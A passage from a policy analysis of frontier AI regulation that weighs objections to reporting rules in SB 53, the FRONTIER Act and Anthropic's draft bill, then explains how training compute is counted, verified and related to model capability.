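When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports under the 2023 order, it estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). It also estimated that between zero and 15 companies would be above its thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's time.

Three trade groups objected that this estimate was too low. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and agreed, saying a report would need input from the staff who run computing clusters, train and test models, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. SIIA (2024), a software industry group, worried most about start-ups. None offered its own figure. The Chamber also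 called 333 hours a maximum, but it is the lowest average the estimate allows. If the rule covered only five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

Reporting would cost little compared with a frontier model even if Commerce's estimate were much too low. If it took ten times as many hours as Commerce estimated, at $200 an hour, a company would spend about $670,000 a year. That is less than 1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the chips in a training run of 10^26 operations. But Commerce counted only the time needed to answer its questions. Audits and extra tests can cost far more, so the objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act than against SB 53.

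Supporters also reply that companies already do most of this work. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a newsletter post that argues for restraint in regulation, says that requiring large developers to assess risks and tell the public about them is "not a major burden". Anthropic made a similar point when it endorsed SB 53. A law is still needed because a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, and a new competitor may never adopt it.

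The trade groups had a more practical complaint about how often reports were due, and asked for one or two a year. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) suggested basing the schedule on how long large training runs usually take, with extra reports when something significant and unexpected happens. That seems better than yearly reporting, since a company could plan, train and release a model between reports. SIIA warned that too much data could make the reports less useful to officials, which is a good reason to keep the regular ones short.

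### Thresholds that reach smaller companies

On 17 October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

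Falling chip prices support his prediction. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations will cost about $1 million in 2030, which many start-ups could afford. The usual response is to add a financial test, as Anthropic's draft does.

Others object to that kind of exemption. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, complains that an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have let a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue train frontier models "while owing nothing". The current bill's basic duties would cover such a laboratory, and its heaviest duties would fall on roughly five companies. Sacks's objection is much weaker against a law like this, because a start-up that crossed the threshold would only have to publish a short report and give notice of serious incidents. Open-source projects are a harder case, because a project that gives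 its model away may have nobody to do the paperwork. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warns that compute thresholds could burden these projects.

### Trade secrets and leaks

A government office that collects reports from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies. It might hold descriptions of how each company guards its weights and of what its models can do if misused. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive", yet proposed that companies notify it by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately gives little protection if an intruder can read the inbox. SIIA asked for isolated storage with strict access controls, and for Commerce to collect only what national defence required.

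These are good arguments for collecting less information and storing it better. The trade groups used them that way and did not ask Commerce to abandon the rule. Officials could also read the most dangerous details at the company's offices and keep only a summary.

In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice raises a similar worry about audits, saying the House draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Redaction and confidentiality rules can stop competitors from reading a report, but they can't address a company's fear of the government itself. Under the Defense Production Act, which would have protected the 2024 reports, the president can allow disclosure by deciding that secrecy would harm national defence.

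### Compelled speech

A company might also argue that a reporting law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California give this argument some weight. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court sided with a social media company that objected to reporting how it defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess for the state whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

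The best reply comes from the second decision, in which the judges objected to making companies give opinions on which speech was harmful but suggested that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be lawful. The risk that a model will help someone grow a pathogen seems to be one of those other kinds. A state would have a weaker case if it asked a company to judge whether its model's political answers were manipulative.

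### Conflicting state rules

An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that state rules on AI training reach further than other state rules on products. When California restricted the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, farmers elsewhere could raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest as before. A developer can't train one part of a model for California and another for Texas, so one state's training rules would in effect apply nationwide.

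This is a strong argument against conflicting rules on how to train a model, but a weaker one against reporting rules. If New York and California set different deadlines for incident reports, a company can meet the shorter one in both states. The duplication wastes some time, but it doesn't force the company to change its model.

Industry's preferred remedy is a federal law that preempts the state laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress doesn't usually preempt state laws without replacing them with federal rules, and that differences between states are rarely enough to persuade it to preempt. Compromise is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. The House draft of June 2026 roughly fits this pattern. LawAI, a legal research group, calls it a compromise in which Representative Trahan accepted broad preemption in return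 for new federal oversight.

Critics fear that states would give up their powers before the federal replacement worked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal for federal law describes preemption in far more detail than thresholds or methods of measurement. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, wants Congress to set a minimum and let states go further, because independent legislatures will think of different things. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow preemption only if the federal law met minimum conditions, and only for the functions it took over.

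### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has accepted part of the argument that disclosure is too weak. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he noted that the company's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He was arguing for outside evaluators who work inside the company.

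A month later, Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, and many AI safety advocates attacked it. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a government licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The payment rule wouldn't prevent this, because a company that disliked a strict evaluator could hire another the next year.

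Critics also said the draft would make a dangerous model too hard to stop. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law defines as catastrophic. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove the risk. The word "imminent" may be the bigger obstacle, because a model could make a biological attack much easier long before anyone planned one.

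Hashim adds that the draft would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risk, and would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said regulators should be able to update rules as needed. Hashim still thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on security and on models that escape containment.

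Anthropic at first defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, later said it was probably time to re-evaluate the harm thresholds borrowed from California, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and should be guarded against abuse (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). He also promised to rewrite the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz objected that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to halt a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. In December Amodei said that he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes'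 *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

Sacks and the safety advocates criticized the same draft for opposite reasons, but both could be right, because a bill can cover too many companies and still do too little about the most dangerous models.

### Government testing, speed limits and bans

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make a model's release depend on government testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying, even as open source, would face a penalty of at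 least $1 million a day.

Officials would see the model itself under this bill, so they would depend much less on the company's account of it. They would still need notice of large training runs so that they could have testers ready, and they would need reports of later changes because a result for one version may not hold for the next. Daniel Ho of Stanford also argues that testing before release should go with reports of harm afterwards, and the bill has no standing system for such reports. The bill would also make the secrecy problem worse, because stolen weights would be far more useful to a spy than a stolen report.

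Amodei now also wants the law to require more than disclosure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he calls for mandatory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development, though he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. One limit would make a company wait before using a new model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

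To enforce a waiting period, a regulator would need to know when it began. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027 but has a nearly complete version on 1 February. A 60-day wait would end on 30 April if it began with the finished model, and on 2 April if it began with the earlier version. The company would therefore have to report when it saved each version and what its staff used each one for, because no outsider could work that out from a release date or a test score.

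A ban would change what companies report. Officials would receive fewer test results on new models, but they would have to track chips and computing clusters to check that nobody was secretly training one. The organisations that favour the strictest limits have long asked for reports of this kind. MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, supported Commerce's 2024 proposal. So did the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) sets out the institute's request for a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for workers, since a worker might be the only person willing to reveal a hidden training run.

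### Facts, values and trust

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Large developers have been filing reports in California since January 2026, so the state could ask them how many hours the work takes. If it takes up much of their safety staff's time, supporters of reporting should want shorter reports. People who want only voluntary reports should reconsider if a small company produces a very dangerous model, or if an accident is caused by a problem that a required report would have revealed.

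Cases in which a report changed a decision would weaken the view that reports change little. For example, a developer might delay a release after outsiders found a gap in its risk assessment, or an agency might use one company's incident report to warn the others. The view would gain support if a developer reported a serious danger and released the model anyway, and no official had the power to respond.

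Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect information. Suppose that halting a model for 45 days costs $2 billion, and that the model might otherwise cause a disaster costing $100 billion. Someone who compares only expected costs would halt it if the chance of disaster were above 2%. Someone who thinks permanent loss of human control is worse than any sum of money would halt it even if the chance were far lower. Better reports might help these two people agree on the probability, but they would still disagree about whether to halt the model.

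People also disagree about how far to trust the executive branch. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself from a "capricious" government that had already targeted it. Mowshowitz also worries about abuse, but he points out that officials already halted Fable without formal procedure, and he thinks a defined power with quick court review would be safer. People who distrust the president tend to have more reason to want public reports and court review than those who trust him, who can accept confidential reports and quick orders from an agency. Both groups could learn from how officials use the reports they receive. If officials used a confidential report to punish a company over an unrelated dispute, the case for reporting only to the government would be much weaker.

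## How training compute is counted and checked

A compute threshold treats companies equally only if they all count operations the same way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One calculates the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and the other from the chips used and how long they ran.

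### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per parameter.

Training takes more work because the computer also has to find out how to improve the parameters. It compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the model. For each parameter, it calculates how a small change would have affected the error, and also how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition, which makes four more operations and six in all:

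Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion (4 × 10^11) active parameters on 30 trillion (3 × 10^13) tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 2 trillion parameters but used 400 billion for each token, a developer who entered the full 2 trillion would get 3.6 × 10^26, five times the correct figure. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, which is usually small but can become large if the training passages are very long.

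### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose the developer trained the same model on 20,000 chips for 104 days, or about 9 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The total is again 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

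The share of peak speed is the easiest number to get wrong. The Commission calls it "GPU utilisation" (GPUs are the chips most developers use), but in monitoring software that term often means the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still do only 40% of the work it could do at peak speed. A developer who entered 95% would get 1.7 × 10^26 operations and wrongly conclude that the run had passed California's threshold.

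Outsiders often have to guess what share of peak speed the chips reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer has disclosed only that it used 370,000 hours of H100 chip time. The Commission assumes 50% and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Assuming 35% would give 4.6 × 10^23.

The two methods can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them on the way back through the model. If a developer recalculates everything, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, a third more than the formula predicts. The Commission lets developers leave out this extra work, so a company that counts from its chips can subtract it.

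### What to include

So far, the example model is below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose the developer then improves it with reinforcement learning that takes 40% as much compute as pre-training, or 2.88 × 10^25 operations. This brings the total to 1.008 × 10^26, just above the threshold, so SB 53 covers the model only if the reinforcement learning compute counts.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training alone, and that recounting after every round of fine-tuning would be a heavy burden, especially since other companies do much of the fine-tuning. They also thought later training used too little compute to matter. Apart from one small robotics model, the most they knew of was 14% of pre-training compute.

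The argument about size is now out of date. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Heim co-wrote the study, which recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the released model. This isn't necessarily a change of mind, since the EU's law already called for a cumulative count, but the study says its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

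The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It also counts integer operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The example model therefore seems to be a frontier model.

Even that depends on what counts as reinforcement learning. The model first generates attempts at a task, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Learning from those attempts takes six more. If the model learns from every attempt, generating them takes a quarter of the compute for reinforcement learning, or 7.2 × 10^24 operations. Without that quarter, the total falls to 9.36 × 10^25, below the threshold. SB 53 refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both steps, but it doesn't specify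 this. It also doesn't mention synthetic data (AI-generated training data) or specify how accurate the count must be.

The general rule in the Commission's guidelines is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data, it must count the compute used to generate all of that data, including any it discards. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best ten.

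This rule can decide whether a model passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations. Suppose its developer also used a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 2 trillion tokens of private data, and kept a tenth of the tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating all the data took 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25. If the developer could count only the part it kept, the total would be about 9.2 × 10^24, below the threshold.

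Developers don't have to count safety tests, failed experiments or research that helped only by teaching the staff something. A large abandoned training run would presumably be exempt too, if none of its results went into the final model. The Commission also exempts the compute used to produce publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. The developer in the example could use this exemption to fall back below the threshold by publishing its 2 trillion tokens, although its competitors could then use the data too. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of this kind encourages companies to design models that comply technically but defeat the purpose of the count.

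The table applies different rules to the example model with 400 billion active parameters. The last row assumes that a model of the same size also wrote 2 trillion tokens of private training data for it.

| What the developer counts | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler prefer | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training, and learning from attempts | 9.4 × 10^25 | No |
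| Pre-training and all reinforcement learning, the likely meaning of SB 53 | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All of that and the private synthetic data, as under the European Commission's guidelines | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, provided the developer uses its best judgement and records its assumptions. A model with an estimate of 8 × 10^24 made this way could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. Developers must first estimate compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep checking as training continues. If it is above, they must notify the Commission, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how they got it.

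The EU's guidelines aren't binding, because only its Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and they don't apply in the United States. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says that what to count and how to report it are unresolved, with no standard method. Heim and Koessler suggest following the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

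Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method is critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 40% difference equals only about three months of growth. Their argument works for the very largest models, since a run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations is far above California's threshold under any of these rules. But the choice of rule matters a great deal to companies whose models are close to the threshold, and these will increasingly be smaller companies.

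### Models built on other companies' models

Counting is harder when one company fine-tunes a model that another company trained. SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that only the company's own computing counts. But the threshold in that definition includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so someone could argue that the company must also count the compute used to train the original model.

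In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) says the statute seems to require a company that fine-tunes a model to count the compute from the original training run. He points out that Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Qwen were large enough and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service, Airbnb might become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not be able to tell, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

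Under the opposite rule, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could fine-tune open models to offer products close to the frontier and have few duties under the law. Curl suggests counting the compute from both companies but covering only those with a substantial business in developing AI. That would exclude Airbnb, though officials would have to decide what "substantial" means. The legislature would also have to act, since the Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

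The EU instead considers how much compute the second company added. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold scales with the original model's compute because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The hypothetical cybersecurity firm from earlier, which fine-tuned such a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, would be far below it. The Commission expects only exceptional modifications to qualify, and a company that does qualify has to document only its own changes.

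A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute has to use a fallback threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose a firm fine-tunes the same model with 4 × 10^24 operations. If it knows the original figure, it has used 2% as much and has no new duties. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, it is above the fallback threshold and takes on the duties for a model with systemic risk. The firm's duties would then depend on what another company had chosen to disclose.

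Neither of the EU's two rules for modified models covers fine-tuning that uses very little compute to make a model much better at one dangerous task. However, the guidelines treat the threshold of one third of the original model's training compute as only an indicative test for a significant change in capabilities or risk, so the Commission could still examine such a case individually.

Distillation raises a similar problem, because the student model gets much of its ability from a teacher model that may have taken far more compute to train. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, though it does count the compute used to produce private data for the student. Curl thinks California may need to count the teacher's training too, since a developer could otherwise train a very large model privately and release only a smaller one distilled from it. But one large teacher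 can have dozens of students, and if its training compute were counted toward each of them, a small model that runs on a phone could count as a frontier model.

### Who can check the figure

Governments mostly depend on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, Britain and the United States (under its 2023 order) all lacked an independent technical way to check reported compute. In California, a company that calculates 9.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the state's threshold, doesn't have to tell the state, so officials may have no figure to check and would have to suspect a mistake before they could ask about it.

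Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both the calculation from the model and the one from the chips, so that officials can compare them. If the chips appear to have performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the formula gives 7.2 × 10^25, officials can ask what the other 4.8 × 10^25 were for. The answer might be recalculated results, or a stage of training that the company left out. Officials would catch honest mistakes and careless omissions this way, but not a determined liar, because the company supplies all the numbers and could choose a share of peak speed that makes the two results agree.

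Cloud companies' billing records are harder for developers to manipulate because the cloud companies keep them. These records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. The example run would appear as about 50 million chip-hours. At full speed, those chips could have performed 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but the run would have exceeded California's threshold only if they averaged more than about 56% of peak speed, which the records don't show. Billing records alone can show that a company stayed below the threshold only if its chips could not have reached it even at full speed.

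Cloud companies' records don't cover an AI developer's own data centres, and no provider sees what a customer does with another provider. Requiring providers to verify their customers' identities would help only if the providers shared information, because a customer could divide its work among several of them. Erben and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act gives officials the power to obtain cloud companies' data.

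Other methods can show that a large training run is taking place, but are less useful for measuring it. In tests on ten kinds of model, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the tests assumed that nobody was trying to disguise the work. Power meters can reveal a large computing centre, but without other evidence they can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation.

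The most direct method would be a counter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but the company designed them to help engineers find faults, and someone who controls the chip's software can access them. Some researchers therefore propose adding a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that development would take between 18 months and four years, and widespread use another four. If work had begun when that paper came out in April 2026, such chips would become common between late 2031 and 2034. Even a perfect counter would record only how many operations a chip performed, so someone would still have to decide which of them went into training a particular model.

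Monitoring could also miss a run that a company spread over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed current legal thresholds this way, though with a substantial loss of efficiency. He proposes protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, and requiring registration of clusters above set limits on memory as well as speed. The simulation extends results from smaller experiments, so it supports planning for such runs more than it shows that anyone is attempting them. Most leading developers have little reason to hide a run entirely, since they want to sell the model. A company is more likely to disclose a run but understate its size, and audits of its records would help more with that.

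### Outside estimates and GPT-4.5

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute if the developer publishes enough. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from the number of parameters and the size of the training data, and for GPT-4 from the chips and the length of training. When a developer reveals less, the estimates become much rougher. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from that Epoch AI could conclude only that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Its range for Claude Opus 4, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, includes California's threshold.

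When Epoch AI has little except a model's benchmark scores, it uses them to estimate the model's training compute. For each benchmark, it fits a curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the amount of compute that matches the model's score on each curve, and takes the median. In one test, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, when the actual figure was 10^24. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute when answering, which may change the relationship between training compute and scores.

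This uncertainty makes it unclear whether training GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25, apparently from benchmark scores. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, in either direction, which gives a range from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so CSIS could be right to count the model as above 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment also wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts placed recent OpenAI models above that level, though it didn't name them.

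Epoch AI's own later work also suggests that the first figure was too low. It estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, according to Rahman, and says GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. If both are right, GPT-4.5 took more than 6.6 × 10^25. That makes it more likely, but not certain, that GPT-4.5 was above California's threshold. The uncertainty had little legal effect, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 before SB 53 took effect. If a similar model were released today, officials would be unsure whether the law applied.

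Erben and colleagues suggest checking companies' claims by investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The developer of such a model might have hidden some of its training, but it might also have found a better training method or distilled a stronger model. An unusually high score is therefore a good reason to ask for records, but it is not evidence of a false report.

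### What would settle the matter

OpenAI could settle the question about GPT-4.5 by disclosing the number of active parameters and training tokens, the chip-hours used and the share of peak speed the chips reached, with separate figures for pre-training and later training. It could give these figures to a regulator in confidence, and an auditor with access to the original logs could then check them.

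Regulators could test whether all developers can count training compute in the same way. They could give several companies and auditors the records of one real training run, including its reinforcement learning and discarded data, and ask each to count the operations under the same written rule. If the answers were within 30% of one another, the rule would be good enough for most purposes. If some were twice as high as others, the threshold would apply differently to similar companies, and the rule would need more detail.

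California could remove much of the current doubt without new hardware. The Department of Technology could recommend that the law specify how to treat synthetic data, attempts generated during reinforcement learning, and other companies' models. The legislature could also require a short confidential notice from any company whose count exceeded half the threshold. The example developer would then have to send the state its calculation even if it counted only pre-training, and officials could decide whether the rest belonged in the total.

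## Whether training compute still tracks capability

An exact count of training compute helps officials only if models that took more compute are still more capable.

### What scaling laws predict

That expectation comes from scaling laws. Researchers train many models of different sizes and record each one's loss, or prediction error. If the design and data stay the same, loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises:

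Loss = L₀ + a × C^(−κ)

Part of a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, would remain however long the training lasted, because some text is unpredictable. Researchers estimate how fast the rest falls as training compute grows by fitting a power law to their results. With the exponent of 0.063 in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 13.5%, and halving it takes about 60,000 times as much.

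The formula predicts a model's average error over a large amount of text, and that average can fall without the model getting better at chemistry. A small average gain can cause a sudden improvement on a task with many steps, like the 32-step cyberattack described earlier. Models with similar overall ability also have different strengths. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general capability index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

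### Capability scores set against compute

The largest study of how compute relates to test scores covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with their training compute, release dates and developers. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. With that increase, a model that scored 50% would be expected to score 69%, and one that scored 90% would be expected to score 95%.

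Compute explained only 32% of the differences in score across all the models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. Even within one company, and after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. At that ratio, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold, could match one trained with 2 × 10^26, twice California's threshold.

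Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the very best models' performance to compute. This is the best evidence for compute thresholds, but it probably overstates compute's importance. Their comparison starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of its period in their data, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in their data, whereas Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4. The data also end before GPT-5.

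Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then related the score to compute:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b represents the quality of the developer's methods and data. With the average k of 0.168, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points.

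GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of its day, scored 2.09. OpenAI's much smaller o1-mini and o4-mini scored 2.16 and 2.47, though Epoch AI thinks both took less than 10^25 operations to train. A tenfold increase in compute would normally produce a lead about as large as o4-mini's over GPT-4.5, yet o4-mini probably used less than a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute. The scores somewhat overstate the small models' overall capability, because the benchmarks emphasise mathematics and reasoning, which OpenAI trained these models to do well. Still, a compute threshold alone would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed both small models, even though they scored higher.

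### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute every year. The table shows what this could mean for a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, just enough to reach California's threshold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for the same ability two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10^25 |
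| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, with post-training | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Catching up with a known ability, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 to 3.9 × 10^23 |

At the two slowest rates, the later model would still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but at the other rates it would be below both thresholds. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for a training run of 10^24 operations would cost about $700,000, which many start-ups could afford.

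The lowest figure comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The pre-training figure, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), covers 231 language models and corresponds to a halving every 8.4 months. Epoch AI's guess comes from Anson Ho's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Most of these estimates are shaky because developers disclose so little. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

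The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from MIRI. It measures how fast the training compute needed to match an ability falls after one developer has reached it. The yearly fall ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold depending on the level of ability, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. Critics also pointed out that developers of later models may have tuned them to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save on training partly by using more compute on each answer. The post's final guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. Still, catch-up progress matters most to an official who wants to know how soon a second company could build a dangerous model.

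Some of the measured progress in efficiency may depend on having a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, examines an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain. But the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer that language models now use grew with the size of the run, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. By their extrapolation, this change and a better balance between model size and data made up 88% of the total gain.

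If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a company with few chips can't benefit fully from the best methods, and compute is a better guide to capability than the table suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities would eventually stop improving if training compute stopped growing. However, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10^18 operations, extrapolated to 10^23, and left out post-training. Epoch AI noted that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason.

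### Post-training and computation at the time of use

Laws that count post-training compute give every operation equal weight, but an operation can add far more capability in post-training than in pre-training. According to Epoch AI's post, the first reasoning models improved about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have with ten times the training compute.

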